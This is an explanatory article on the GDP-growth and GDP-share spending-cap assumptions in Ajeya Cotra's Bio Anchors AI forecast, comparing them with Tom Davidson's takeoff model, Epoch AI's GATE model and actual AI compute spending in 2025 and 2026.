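# GDP growth and GDP-share spending caps in AI compute forecasts

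## What do the GDP assumptions do in the Bio Anchors forecast?

*Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, released in 2020. It forecasts the arrival date of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that TAI would make the economy grow ten times as fast as before.

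Cotra treats computing power, or compute, as a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to the research group Epoch AI's guide to the report. The question of when AI will be capable enough therefore becomes, in Holden Karnofsky's lay summary *Forecasting transformative AI*, when it will be affordable to train an AI model to do the hardest tasks humans can do. Training, the process in which a model learns from a vast number of examples or attempts, is expensive. Cotra first estimates how much compute it would take, using comparisons with biology such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime. She then estimates the year in which somebody could pay for it.

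Cotra assumes that spending on one training run can reach at most 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, and that this economy grows at about 3% a year. These assumptions determine how large the budget can be in 2050 or 2080, but they don't affect how much compute TAI requires.

### The affordability calculation

Forecasters count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A raw count misses the fact that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so Cotra's model adjusts for them. Tom Davidson, who later extended Bio Anchors into a model of his own, writes the adjusted quantity in his *Takeoff speeds report* as a product of three terms:

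effective compute = dollars spent on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic multiplier

FLOP per dollar rises as chips improve. The algorithmic multiplier starts at 1 in 2020 and rises as researchers find more efficient methods. If a later method needs half as many FLOP for the same result, the multiplier is 2. Effective compute is therefore the number of FLOP the same result would have required with 2020 algorithms. TAI becomes affordable in the year when the effective compute of the largest training run (the most expensive training of one model up to then) passes the amount TAI requires.

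Cotra spreads probability for that requirement over a very wide range, with a median that Davidson gives as 10^35 FLOP. The model outputs a probability for each year, and Karnofsky reports the results as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

Davidson calculates that a $1 billion training run in 2030 would amount to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP of effective compute, if hardware and algorithms improve as Bio Anchors projects. That is 500,000 times too little for the median requirement. Closing the gap with money alone would cost $500 trillion, about six times annual world output. Spending can supply two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the rest has to come from better chips and algorithms.

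The dollar term represents willingness to spend, which is the most that any one actor would pay for the compute for a single training run in a given year. It is narrower than an AI project's budget, which also covers salaries, data and smaller experiments, and narrower still than a technology company's capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as data centres and chips that serve many training runs and users.

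### The path of spending

Around 2020, Cotra guessed that the most expensive unreleased training run had cost $2 million to $8 million, according to passages collected in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by Rose Hadshar with the Forecasting Research Institute. (XPT is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise the institute ran in 2022.) Cotra expected spending to grow quickly at first, reaching $1 billion by 2025. That meant doubling the largest budget about every six months, which she thought was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google.

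Spending grows more slowly after 2025. Cotra set the growth rate for this period by guessing at spending in about 2040 and working backwards. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and she thought a large technology company might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion against its market value for a project that promised TAI. She concluded that a company could put hundreds of billions into such a project by about 2040. The whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final training run, which left roughly $100 billion for that run. She then calculated the doubling time needed to go from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040.

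The forecast also caps spending on compute at a share of GDP. Cotra set the cap at 1%, by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as GDP. She assumed GDP grows 3% a year, close to the average US rate over the last few decades.

The 1% is a share of frontier GDP, the model's term for the GDP of the largest national economy. The United States produces about a quarter of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, so Davidson puts Cotra's ceiling at 0.25% of GWP. It is easy to misread the 1% as a share of GWP, which would make the ceiling four times as high. Spending would need two more doublings to reach it, plus a little extra because the ceiling keeps rising, so the ceiling would start to limit spending four to six years later.

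Cotra meant all of these inputs to be provisional, and wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, that many of them "aren't pinned down well". Hadshar notes that by 2022 Cotra thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely than she had before.

### Two years or two and a half?

Accounts of Bio Anchors disagree about the doubling time after 2025. Some give two years, as Cotra does. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she writes that the rise from $1 billion to $100 billion "suggests a doubling time of about two years". The exact figure is slightly longer, about 2.3 years, because a hundredfold increase over 15 years requires 6.6 doublings.

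The spreadsheet with Cotra's best-guess inputs uses a spending doubling time of 2.5 years. Davidson reads it that way, as do Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra reviewed their post and confirmed to them that it made sense to treat the input as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. Davidson also mentions $4 billion as roughly what Bio Anchors projects for the largest run in 2030. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would reach $4 billion by 2030 with a 2.5-year doubling time, but $5.7 billion with a two-year doubling time.

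Hadshar reconciles the two-year and 2.5-year figures by suggesting that spending doubles every two years until 2040, then more slowly as it nears the ceiling. This doesn't fit well with the input's label, which describes the doubling time at the start of the period, in 2025. Rounding may be a better explanation, since 2.3 is about midway between the two figures. Either way, reproducing Cotra's headline probabilities requires 2.5 years, although two years is a fair report of her prose.

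### When spending meets the ceiling

These inputs determine when spending reaches the ceiling. The calculation below is a simplification and not Cotra's own. It treats the ceiling as a sharp limit and assumes that US GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year after inflation. One percent of GDP is then about $240 billion in 2025, roughly 240 times the cost of a $1 billion training run. The gap shrinks at the growth rate of spending minus the growth rate of GDP.

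| Year | Spending, 2-year doubling | Spending, 2.5-year doubling | Ceiling (1% of US GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $240 billion |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | $4 billion | $280 billion |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $330 billion |
| 2040 | $180 billion | $64 billion | $380 billion |
| 2045 | $440 billion (at ceiling) | $260 billion | $440 billion |
| 2050 | $510 billion (at ceiling) | $510 billion (at ceiling) | $510 billion |
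| 2100 | $2.2 trillion (at ceiling) | $2.2 trillion (at ceiling) | $2.2 trillion |

If spending doubles every two years, it reaches the ceiling around 2042, at about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. A doubling time of 2.5 years delays this to around 2047, at about $470 billion. Starting from $300 million, Cotra's conservative forecast for 2025, would add another four or five years, about as much as the longer doubling time does.

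Davidson's summary, in which spending doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of GDP and then grows at 3% a year, simplifies Cotra's curve, which bends more gently. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* describes all three terms of the affordability formula as logistic curves, which rise exponentially at first and then level off towards a maximum. Hadshar likewise says that the doubling time lengthens and that spending eventually grows at the same rate as GDP.

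If spending as a share of the ceiling follows a logistic curve that starts with a 2.5-year doubling time, it is only halfway to the ceiling in 2047, at about $235 billion. The sharp version reaches the ceiling that year, but the smooth version does not reach 90% of it until about 2056. In the smooth version, spending growth also starts to slow noticeably in the late 2030s, so the ceiling has some effect on the forecast well before spending gets near it.

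### Growth after the ceiling

In Davidson's reading of the best-guess spreadsheet, the spending ceiling also slows the growth of effective compute from about 84% a year to about 59%. These are continuous growth rates, so the total is the sum of the rates for spending, FLOP per dollar and the algorithmic multiplier. Spending and FLOP per dollar both double every 2.5 years at first, which is a continuous rate of 28%. The algorithmic multiplier doubles every two to three years, depending on which biological comparison sets the requirement, and Davidson uses about 28% for it as well. When spending reaches the ceiling, its growth rate drops to 3%.

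The effective compute of the largest training run multiplies by 2.3 each year before the ceiling and by 1.8 each year after it. Davidson calculates that growth of four orders of magnitude takes 11 years at the faster rate and 15 at the slower one. Effective compute keeps growing after the ceiling because chips and algorithms keep improving, but spending's share of the growth falls from a third to about a twentieth. In the sharp version with a 2.5-year doubling time, budgets grow by a factor of 470 between 2025 and 2047, then by a factor of less than five over the rest of the century.

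According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, judging by Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans.

The spending cap binds in the 2040s, so it would do little to delay TAI if the compute requirement is low enough to meet before then. According to Hadshar, Cotra's best-guess inputs give a 46% probability that the compute for TAI is affordable by 2050 and a 78% probability by 2100. Almost all of that 32-point increase falls in the slow period after the cap binds, and it is the part of the forecast most sensitive to setting the cap at 1% of GDP.

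The 3% GDP growth rate matters even later in the forecast. Heim reports that in Cotra's forecast, FLOP per dollar levels off by 2100 after improving by six orders of magnitude, and algorithmic progress levels off after one to five, depending on the biological comparison. At a steady 28% a year, one order of magnitude takes about eight years and five take about 40. Where the algorithmic maximum is low, algorithmic progress ends before spending reaches the ceiling, and growth after the ceiling is well below 59%. Once chips have levelled off too, only GDP growth still raises effective compute, and at 3% a year another tenfold increase takes 78 years.

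## Why 1% of GDP, and how does it compare with real spending?

Cotra based the 1% on what the United States spent on its largest technology projects. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she estimates that the Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of a year's GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme about 3.6%, spread over its four peak years. Those averages are 0.34% and 0.9% of GDP a year. Heim, in *Transformative AI and Compute*, rounds both to about 0.5% a year for four years. He adds that Cotra goes higher because AI would be worth more, economically and strategically, so an actor might spend up to 1% of GDP on it for up to five years.

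This argument concerns a whole programme, while the ceiling in the model applies to the compute for one training run. A programme that took 1% of GDP for five years would cost 5% of a year's GDP. Cotra's ratio of project cost to final-run compute is between two and ten, which leaves 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP for the run. By the same ratio, a budget the size of Apollo's would leave 0.36% to 1.8%, and one the size of the Manhattan Project's only 0.17% to 0.85%. So 1% for a single run is reasonable if TAI attracts at least as large a share of GDP as Apollo did, but too high if it attracts only as much as the Manhattan Project.

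### An earlier use of the same figure

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) had already used the 1% limit to estimate how long AI experiments could keep growing. OpenAI had found that the compute in the largest experiments was doubling every 3.5 months. Chips were getting cheaper far more slowly, so Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that the richest actor, probably the US government, could spend at most 1% of GDP, then about $200 billion, on one experiment. Starting from $10 million, the cost would reach that limit in five to six years.

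Carey set a separate limit of $20 billion for private companies, based on the research and development budgets of Amazon and Google. Cotra's model uses the same ceiling whether a government or a company pays.

Carey's footnote puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at around 1% of GDP, which seems too high. The passage quoted in support says that the project's total cost over three years was nearly 1% of 1945 GDP, so average annual spending would have been about a third of that. Berg and Ho's (2025) Epoch AI newsletter article, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, puts the peak at 0.4%.

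| Estimate | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Hadshar | 0.34% of GDP a year for five years | 0.9% a year for four years |
| Carey | 1% at peak (probably a three-year total) | about 0.5% at peak (all of NASA) |
| Berg and Ho | 0.4% at peak | 0.8% at peak (all of NASA) |

Apart from Carey's figure for the Manhattan Project, all of these annual shares are below 1%. Cotra's ceiling is slightly above Apollo's share and two to three times the Manhattan Project's.

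### What a megaproject budget would buy

Berg and Ho convert the peak shares of GDP into current dollars, which gives about $122 billion a year for the Manhattan Project and $244 billion for NASA. They then estimate the largest training run the US government could pay for by spending the larger sum every year for three years. They assume that 80% of the money goes to hardware, that chips deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year, and that the final run uses the whole stock of chips for 100 days. This gives about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales trends, gives about 3 × 10^29. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

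Even that run would be almost six orders of magnitude short of the median requirement in Bio Anchors, before any allowance for better algorithms.

The second estimate assumes that Berg and Ho's national project would pool the chips that US companies were already on course to buy, at an average of about $230 billion a year. Private firms would therefore spend close to Apollo's share of GDP on this hardware even without the project.

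### Are state projects the right comparison?

The US government did not expect the Manhattan Project or Apollo to earn money, so their budgets are evidence of what a state will pay for security or prestige. A company that expects revenue can keep spending until investors stop believing they will get their money back, so its limit could be higher or lower than a government's.

Private investment booms may be a better guide. Parekh (2026), in *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI. Capex, Gemini & DeepSeek. ARD #170*, describes a Brookings Institution study that compares the AI build-out with earlier booms, including railroads, electrification, telecoms and the internet. Tuoi Tre News (2026) reports in *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* that AI has already drawn more money, in dollars, than railways or the internet did. The ranking is different when spending is measured as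 a share of GDP. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tunguz puts railroads at 6.0% of US GDP at their peak and telecoms at 1.2% in 2000. These totals for whole industries show that investors together will put far more than 1% of GDP into a technology, but not that any one investor would put 1% into a single project.

Cotra's choice of a national economy also drew an objection on LessWrong, where she posted the draft. A reader argued that the money would probably come from multinational corporations, which depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. The reader thought a company like Alphabet might operate everywhere except China, and that even then the ceiling would be about four times as high. A company has no army or welfare system to pay for, so it could commit a larger share of its resources than a government, but it has fewer resources to start with.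 The reader guessed that these differences roughly cancel out, leaving 1% of total output as a fair limit.

Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of GWP but wanted to lower the percentage when she tried it, because she expected coordination across the whole world to be weaker than within something the size of a nation. There were also more reference points for national GDP, so she kept it, though she felt "pretty uncertain" about the choice. She defended the dollar amount more than the choice of US GDP as the base. One percent of US GDP and 0.25% of GWP are about the same sum today, and they would diverge only if the US share of world output changed.

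In the same exchange, Cotra suggested a more detailed way to work out what a rational firm would invest, based on estimates of the economic surplus TAI would create, how much of it the developer could capture, and how large the leading firms will be. The reader thought firms might spend more than the rational amount, out of curiosity or altruism. Cotra thought they were more likely to spend less, because TAI could be more profitable than anything before it and companies can raise only so much capital. Davidson later used wages to set a spending ceiling, which is closer to Cotra's method than to a megaproject budget.

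### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported. They planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published that October: about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Berg and Ho's conversions imply a US GDP of about $30.5 trillion. Using that figure, the four companies spent 1.3% of GDP in 2025 and planned to spend up to 2.4% in 2026, or slightly less after accounting for GDP growth in 2026.

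Amazon's planned spending alone is about 0.7% of GDP, close to NASA's share at the height of Apollo, although some of it pays for warehouses. It is also eleven times the limit Carey set for a private company in 2018, though that limit was for one experiment. Companies have proved able to raise money on the scale of a state megaproject, which supports Cotra's decision to apply the same ceiling to companies and governments.

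None of this means that spending has passed her ceiling, which is about $305 billion for one training run at current prices. The $740 billion is the combined budget of four companies, and the assets it buys will be used for many training runs and to serve customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies known for the largest models, together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

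Developers spend most of their research compute budget on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

A developer can't spend more on a single run than its total compute bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or close to $40 billion a year. A run that used a full year of spending at that rate would cost about an eighth of the ceiling. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year, and at that pace the annual total would pass 1% of US GDP around the start of 2028. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that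 OpenAI raised its projected compute bill by more than $250 billion between February and July 2026. The new total of $856 billion is almost three times the ceiling, but it covers several years and every use of the hardware.

### The cost of the largest run

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run to date using Epoch AI's database of AI models, the best public record of training costs. As of July 2026, that run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023 prices, about ten times as much as GPT-4. A $500 million run is 0.0016% of US GDP, so the 1% ceiling is about 600 times higher.

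The record could well be too low, because the database has cost estimates for only some models and developers don't publish what they spend. In August 2026, Jeetu Patel, the president of the network equipment company Cisco, gave a much higher figure of $3 billion to $5 billion for training one frontier model, according to 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. This is an executive's remark, and it may include more than the final training run. Even $5 billion would be only a sixtieth of the ceiling.

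| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies, 2026 plans | up to $740 billion | 2.4% |
| Capital spending, four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | 1.3% |
| Cotra's ceiling for one run | $305 billion | 1% |
| Anthropic's compute, annualised, late 2026 | $40 billion | 0.13% |
| One frontier model, by Patel's figure | $3–5 billion | 0.010–0.016% |
| Largest run in Epoch AI's database | hundreds of millions | about 0.002% |

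An Astral Codex Ten post calls Cotra "pretty close" on willingness to spend and credits her with more or less predicting the data centre boom. But the post defines willingness to spend as what companies will spend on chips and data centres in general, whereas Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run. Her $1 billion forecast for 2025 looks somewhat high compared with the database and low compared with Patel's figure.

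Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) borrowed her ceiling but started from a lower figure. It estimated when the cost of the largest training run would cross 1% of 2021 US GDP, or $233 billion. Extending the past trend gave 2032. The best guess, which allowed for slower growth and started from $380 million in 2025, was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062. That starting point is in line with the database so far. Epoch AI's later study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

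### Renting a cluster or buying it

The cost of a run depends on how one charges for the chips. In its 2023 report Epoch AI gives a formula for the amortised cost, which charges the run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses:

amortised hardware cost = (training time ÷ working life of the chips) × number of chips × price per chip

Electricity is an additional cost. The rented cost is the training time multiplied by the number of chips and the hourly rental price per chip. It includes energy, maintenance and the cloud company's profit, so Epoch AI treats it as an upper bound on what the run costs a developer that owns its chips. The purchase price of the cluster is much larger than either cost because it covers years of use.

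Cotra used rental prices for compute, so her ceiling should be compared with the cost of using a cluster for a training run, not the price of buying one. A note that Hadshar quotes gives her price as about $1 an hour for an Nvidia V100 chip, and adds that big companies get compute two to three times cheaper. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware, which is two thirds of the current ceiling. But if the chips last four years, a 100-day run on the whole machine has an amortised hardware cost of about $14 billion, less than a twentieth of the ceiling.

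The same arithmetic weakens the megaproject argument. Berg and Ho consider three years of spending at Apollo's share of GDP, which would total $732 billion, or 2.4% of a year's GDP. If the hardware lasted four years, a 100-day run would use about $50 billion of that investment, or 0.16% of GDP. A 100-day run with an amortised cost of 1% of GDP would need a cluster worth about 15% of a year's GDP. If the chips lasted only two years, as Epoch AI assumed in 2023, the cluster would need to be worth 7% of GDP, still twice Cotra's estimate of Apollo's total cost. A longer run would need a smaller cluster, but XPT forecasters tended to agree that experiments of more than a few months are unwise.

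A training run that cost 1% of GDP is hard to imagine as a stand-alone project like Apollo. It would be easier to pay for if the economy had already built the hardware for other uses and could rent it out for a few months. Capital spending in 2025 and 2026 is a step towards such an economy, even though the largest training runs still cost a tiny fraction of 1% of GDP.

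## What do later models use instead of the 1% ceiling?

Cotra's ceiling is a judgement about how much of its output a country would devote to one project. Later models instead estimate how quickly the world could make more chips, and how much compute would be worth buying once AI does paid work. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) introduced the Full Takeoff Model, which extends Bio Anchors this way. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Davidson considers AGI harder to build than TAI, so he raises Cotra's median compute requirement tenfold, to 10^36 FLOP.

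### Davidson's spending equation

Bio Anchors projects spending on the largest training run as a single quantity. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson splits it into three:

dollars on the largest run = GWP × compute share × run share

The compute share is the fraction of GWP that the world spends on compute for any purpose. The run share is the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest training run. Separating them matters because a developer can make its run bigger by taking over existing chips, even if chip production doesn't rise.

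This equation is a simplification, since it treats the world as making all its chips afresh each year. The simulation lets chips accumulate:

world compute next year = world compute this year + GWP × compute share × FLOP per dollar

The largest run then gets a fraction of the whole stock. Davidson also uses "dollars" to measure the number of chips at constant prices. If buyers bid up the price of a chip, he doesn't count the increase as extra spending, so his figures will be lower than actual spending in a boom.

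### What changes at wake-up

Spending in the model speeds up at "wake-up", when investors and governments see AI's economic potential. Davidson places this at the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020. He puts world GDP at about $100 trillion and labour's share at about half, so 6% of tasks corresponds to roughly $3 trillion a year in wages. "Readily" means that firms could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Wake-up can come well before AI earns $3 trillion, because firms need not have adapted yet.

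Davidson expects that after wake-up, chip supply will limit spending more than willingness to pay will. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of somebody who wanted to buy $100 billion of AI chips in 2022. Nvidia, which had a large share of the market, was then earning only about $10 billion a year from data centres, so the buyer would have had to settle for unsuitable chips or wait for new factories. Davidson looked at four kinds of evidence to estimate how fast production could expand. The growth rates are continuous, like those given earlier for Bio Anchors.

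| Evidence | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| Revenue of the semiconductor industry | 6–18% |
| Revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC | 14–29% |
| Munitions output during the Second World War | 20–45% |
| Number of chip factories, if it doubles in the time it takes to build one | 14–35% |

Davidson gave industry revenue the least weight, because demand would be much higher after wake-up. He turned the other three into rough ranges and averaged their midpoints, which gave 22% a year. A rate below 10% or above 40% would surprise him. If GWP grows at 3% a year, the compute share must grow at about 19% for total spending on compute to grow at 22%.

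Recent spending has grown faster than this. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending for 2026 that is up to 80% above their 2025 total, a continuous growth rate of up to 59%. The comparison is loose, because this money also pays for buildings and for more expensive chips. Output of AI chips can also grow faster than total chip production, because factories can shift capacity to them from other chips. Davidson's model doesn't distinguish AI chips from other chips, which he considers a weakness.

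The run share can rise much faster than the compute share, but not for as long. Davidson thinks it could realistically reach about 10%, for example if one developer used 30% of the world's compute for four months. In 2022 the largest known run was three or four orders of magnitude below that level. He expected the gap to shrink to one or two orders of magnitude by 2030, as training budgets grew faster than the world's stock of chips. From 2030 until wake-up, the model holds the run share constant.

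Davidson's figures for how fast the run share grows after wake-up are inconsistent. The summary gives both a tripling every year and a growth rate of 72%, but continuous growth of 72% only doubles the share each year. Tripling requires 110%, which he also mentions in the full report before settling on about 75%. The share takes about three years to grow tenfold at 75% and about two at 110%.

Davidson's headline growth rate for spending on the largest run is 97% a year, the sum of 22% growth in total spending and 75% growth in the largest run's share of it. Once that share reaches its limit, the rate falls to 22%. Over 20 years, 22% growth multiplies the budget by about 80, while 3% growth, the rate at the Bio Anchors ceiling, doesn't quite double it.

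### Where the 10% ceiling comes from

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* caps the compute share at 10% of GWP, or about $10 trillion a year. He starts from the roughly 60% of GDP that goes to wages, and argues that if AI systems take over the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share to rent the chips they run on. He then lowers the figure to 10% because AI systems have other costs and because the world may pay less for them than it now pays workers. For example, a shortage of machines or buildings could limit what additional cognitive work is worth.

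The wage comparison supports the order of magnitude, but most of the reduction to 10% is guesswork. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson puts labour's share of world GDP at about 50%, and starting from that figure would make little difference. A forecaster who expected AI to earn half as much as workers do now would get a ceiling of 25% to 30%.

If the compute share and the run share both reach 10%, the largest run costs 1% of GWP. That is about $1.2 trillion at the current size of the world economy, or four times Cotra's ceiling. Davidson thinks the higher limit is reasonable because AI would already be generating tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time developers trained AGI. By contrast, Apollo, which Cotra uses as a comparison, had to rely on money from the rest of the economy.

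Davidson's full report is inconsistent about these limits. Right after setting the ceiling at 10% of GWP, Davidson asks "Why 30%?", and a footnote calculates that 30% would allow 3% of GWP for one run. The figures of 10% and 1% are probably the ones to use, because the summary gives a limit of about 1% of GWP for one run and the full report's explanation of the ceiling ends at 10%.

A separate limit on hardware research has a similar discrepancy. This limit affects how much compute a budget buys, because research raises FLOP per dollar. The full report sets it at 3% of GWP, about $2.5 trillion a year, but the summary sets it at 1%. To get the 3% figure, Davidson assumes that chip revenue is heading for $30 trillion, again 30% of GWP, and that the industry spends about a sixth of its revenue on research. That gives $5 trillion, which he halves because the world spends only about $2 trillion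 on all research. The summary's research limit is a third of the full report's, and its limit for one run is likewise a third of the footnote's. Davidson probably cut the main ceiling from 30% to 10%, scaled the other two limits to match, and missed some passages when he revised the text.

The choice between a 1% and a 3% limit on research spending matters less than it might seem. Davidson expects research spending to grow at 17% a year after wake-up, starting from about $70 billion. At that rate, spending would take about 15 years to reach 1% of GWP and 21 years to reach 3%.

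### Why the model rarely reaches its ceiling

Davidson reports that the model usually produces AGI before the world spends 10% of GWP on compute. A rough calculation shows that spending grows too slowly to reach that share first. The market for AI chips was about $20 billion when he wrote, or 0.02% of GWP. If that share grew 19% a year, it would take 33 years to reach 10%. Starting from the whole semiconductor industry's revenue, about $550 billion, it would still take 15 years. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI needs only about five years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them.

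The ceiling could still matter if progress is slow. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. Of those that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took more than 12.5 years to get there from 20% automation. In such cases the compute share has time to approach 10%, especially if it starts high.

Replacing 10% with 20% would therefore change little in most of the simulations. The growth rates after wake-up and the limit on the run share matter more, because they determine spending in the years when AI is becoming capable enough to automate most work. Davidson acknowledges that the model doesn't explain why anyone invests, and calls its treatment of investment before and after wake-up "hacky assumptions".

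### GDP growth inside the model

In the Full Takeoff Model, GDP would grow 3% a year without AI automation, from a growing workforce and general productivity improvements. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. A production function is a formula for how much output an economy gets from its inputs, which here are capital, human labour and AI systems running on effective compute.

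The *Takeoff speeds report* explains the effect on GDP with a simplified version:

GWP = K^0.5 × L^(0.5 × (1 − f)) × C^(0.5 × f)

K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute used to produce goods and services, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. When f is zero, compute has no effect on output. As f rises, compute replaces labour, and because compute grows far faster than the workforce, GWP growth rises too. AI's contribution to GWP growth is half of f multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds 10 percentage points to growth when it has automated 20% of tasks, and 30 points when it has automated 60%.

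This creates a feedback loop. A larger GWP allows more spending on compute, which makes larger training runs possible. Those runs produce AI that can automate more tasks, which raises GWP again. Davidson assumes that each extra percentage point of GWP growth adds one percentage point to the growth of compute spending. If AI raises GWP growth from 3% to 7% a year, total compute spending grows at 26% a year instead of 22%. Once AI has automated about 45% of tasks, automation adds more to spending growth than the original 22%.

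In Davidson's median simulation results, GWP takes 21 years to double when full automation is ten years away, close to the 3% trend. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. Cotra's constant 3% therefore matches the early part of Davidson's forecast well, but not the last decade before full automation.

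Davidson thinks these growth rates are probably too high, because firms in the model use AI as soon as it is capable enough. The full model does include some bottlenecks. With unlimited AGI but no additional capital, GDP would rise only about sixfold, a figure he calls a wild guess. However, the link between GWP and spending may be too weak. AI could help chipmakers build factories faster long before it has much effect on schools or hospitals, but Davidson lets chip production speed up only as much as the whole economy.

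### GATE: investment without a fixed ceiling

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a 2025 economic model from Epoch AI, tries to supply the missing account of investment. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment to maximize a representative household's consumption over time, with future consumption discounted. The planner can invest in compute, in hardware and software research, or in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. Spending a dollar on compute makes sense if the extra consumption it eventually produces justifies giving up a dollar of consumption today.

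GATE uses adjustment costs instead of a ceiling on spending as a share of GDP. These costs make a given amount of new capital more expensive when the economy builds it quickly, so a planner who wants ten times as many data centres will spread the construction over several years. Adjustment costs restrain growth much as Davidson's 22% growth rate does, but they allow faster growth at a higher price. Users can change the size of these costs, the limits on hardware efficiency and the compute that full automation requires.

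GDP growth in GATE also depends on AI, because automation raises output and the planner reinvests part of the gain. But *GATE* leaves out non-AI productivity growth, which is part of Davidson's 3% baseline.

Using a planner resembles Cotra's suggestion, in the LessWrong exchange, of working out what a rational firm would invest. But a firm would count only the profit it could keep, while the planner counts every benefit to society, including benefits to customers and competitors. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring. Real investors don't know this, and they have to raise the money. GATE's optimal investment is therefore better read as what AI would be worth to society than as a forecast of company budgets, and it is probably higher than actual spending.

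Two optional additions make the planner behave more like real investors. One makes the planner uncertain about how much compute automation requires, and it updates its beliefs as results come in. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment. The other makes the planner ignore some of the wider benefits of research, by an amount the user sets. Neither represents competition between companies or limits on what they can borrow. Epoch AI chose a single planner to avoid making arbitrary assumptions about how the markets for AI and compute work.

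GATE's investment figures also cover much more than a single training run, because the model's planner builds up a stock of compute and divides it between training and inference (running trained models). Investment equal to several per cent of world output would therefore not imply that any one run cost 1% of output.

In *Comments from Ryan*, one of the outside reviews Epoch AI published, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that GATE improves on earlier models in showing how money earned from automation pays for more chip factories. He spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it. His main objection is that GATE seems to ignore what AI could do once it is faster or better than people, including whether it could speed up the building of those factories. If it could, adjustment costs would fall as AI improved, and investment would grow faster than GATE projects.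 Davidson sees much the same limitation in his own treatment of chip production.

Greenblatt also points out that GATE doesn't separate research experiments from training and inference, although he thinks experiments use more compute than either. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the omission matters for deriving the size of the largest run from total investment. When Greenblatt tried GATE's online version, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He wasn't sure which inputs caused the difference.

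### How the models compare

Some later models stay closer to Cotra's method. Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model still caps training spending, but at a share of gross world product instead of GDP. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released a model in December 2025 that projects compute growth will eventually slow. To estimate when an automated coder will arrive, it converts the past trend in the length of tasks AI can complete into a trend in effective compute, then extends that trend to the level an automated coder would need. A forecaster could keep the same compute projection but take the required level from Bio Anchors instead.

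The table compares Bio Anchors with the two models that depart furthest from its treatment of spending.

| | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Frontier GDP | GWP | World output |
| Ceiling | 1% for one run | 10% for all compute, so about 1% for one run | No fixed share |
| GDP growth | 3% a year throughout | 3% a year, plus the effect of AI automation | Depends on investment and automation, with no other productivity growth |
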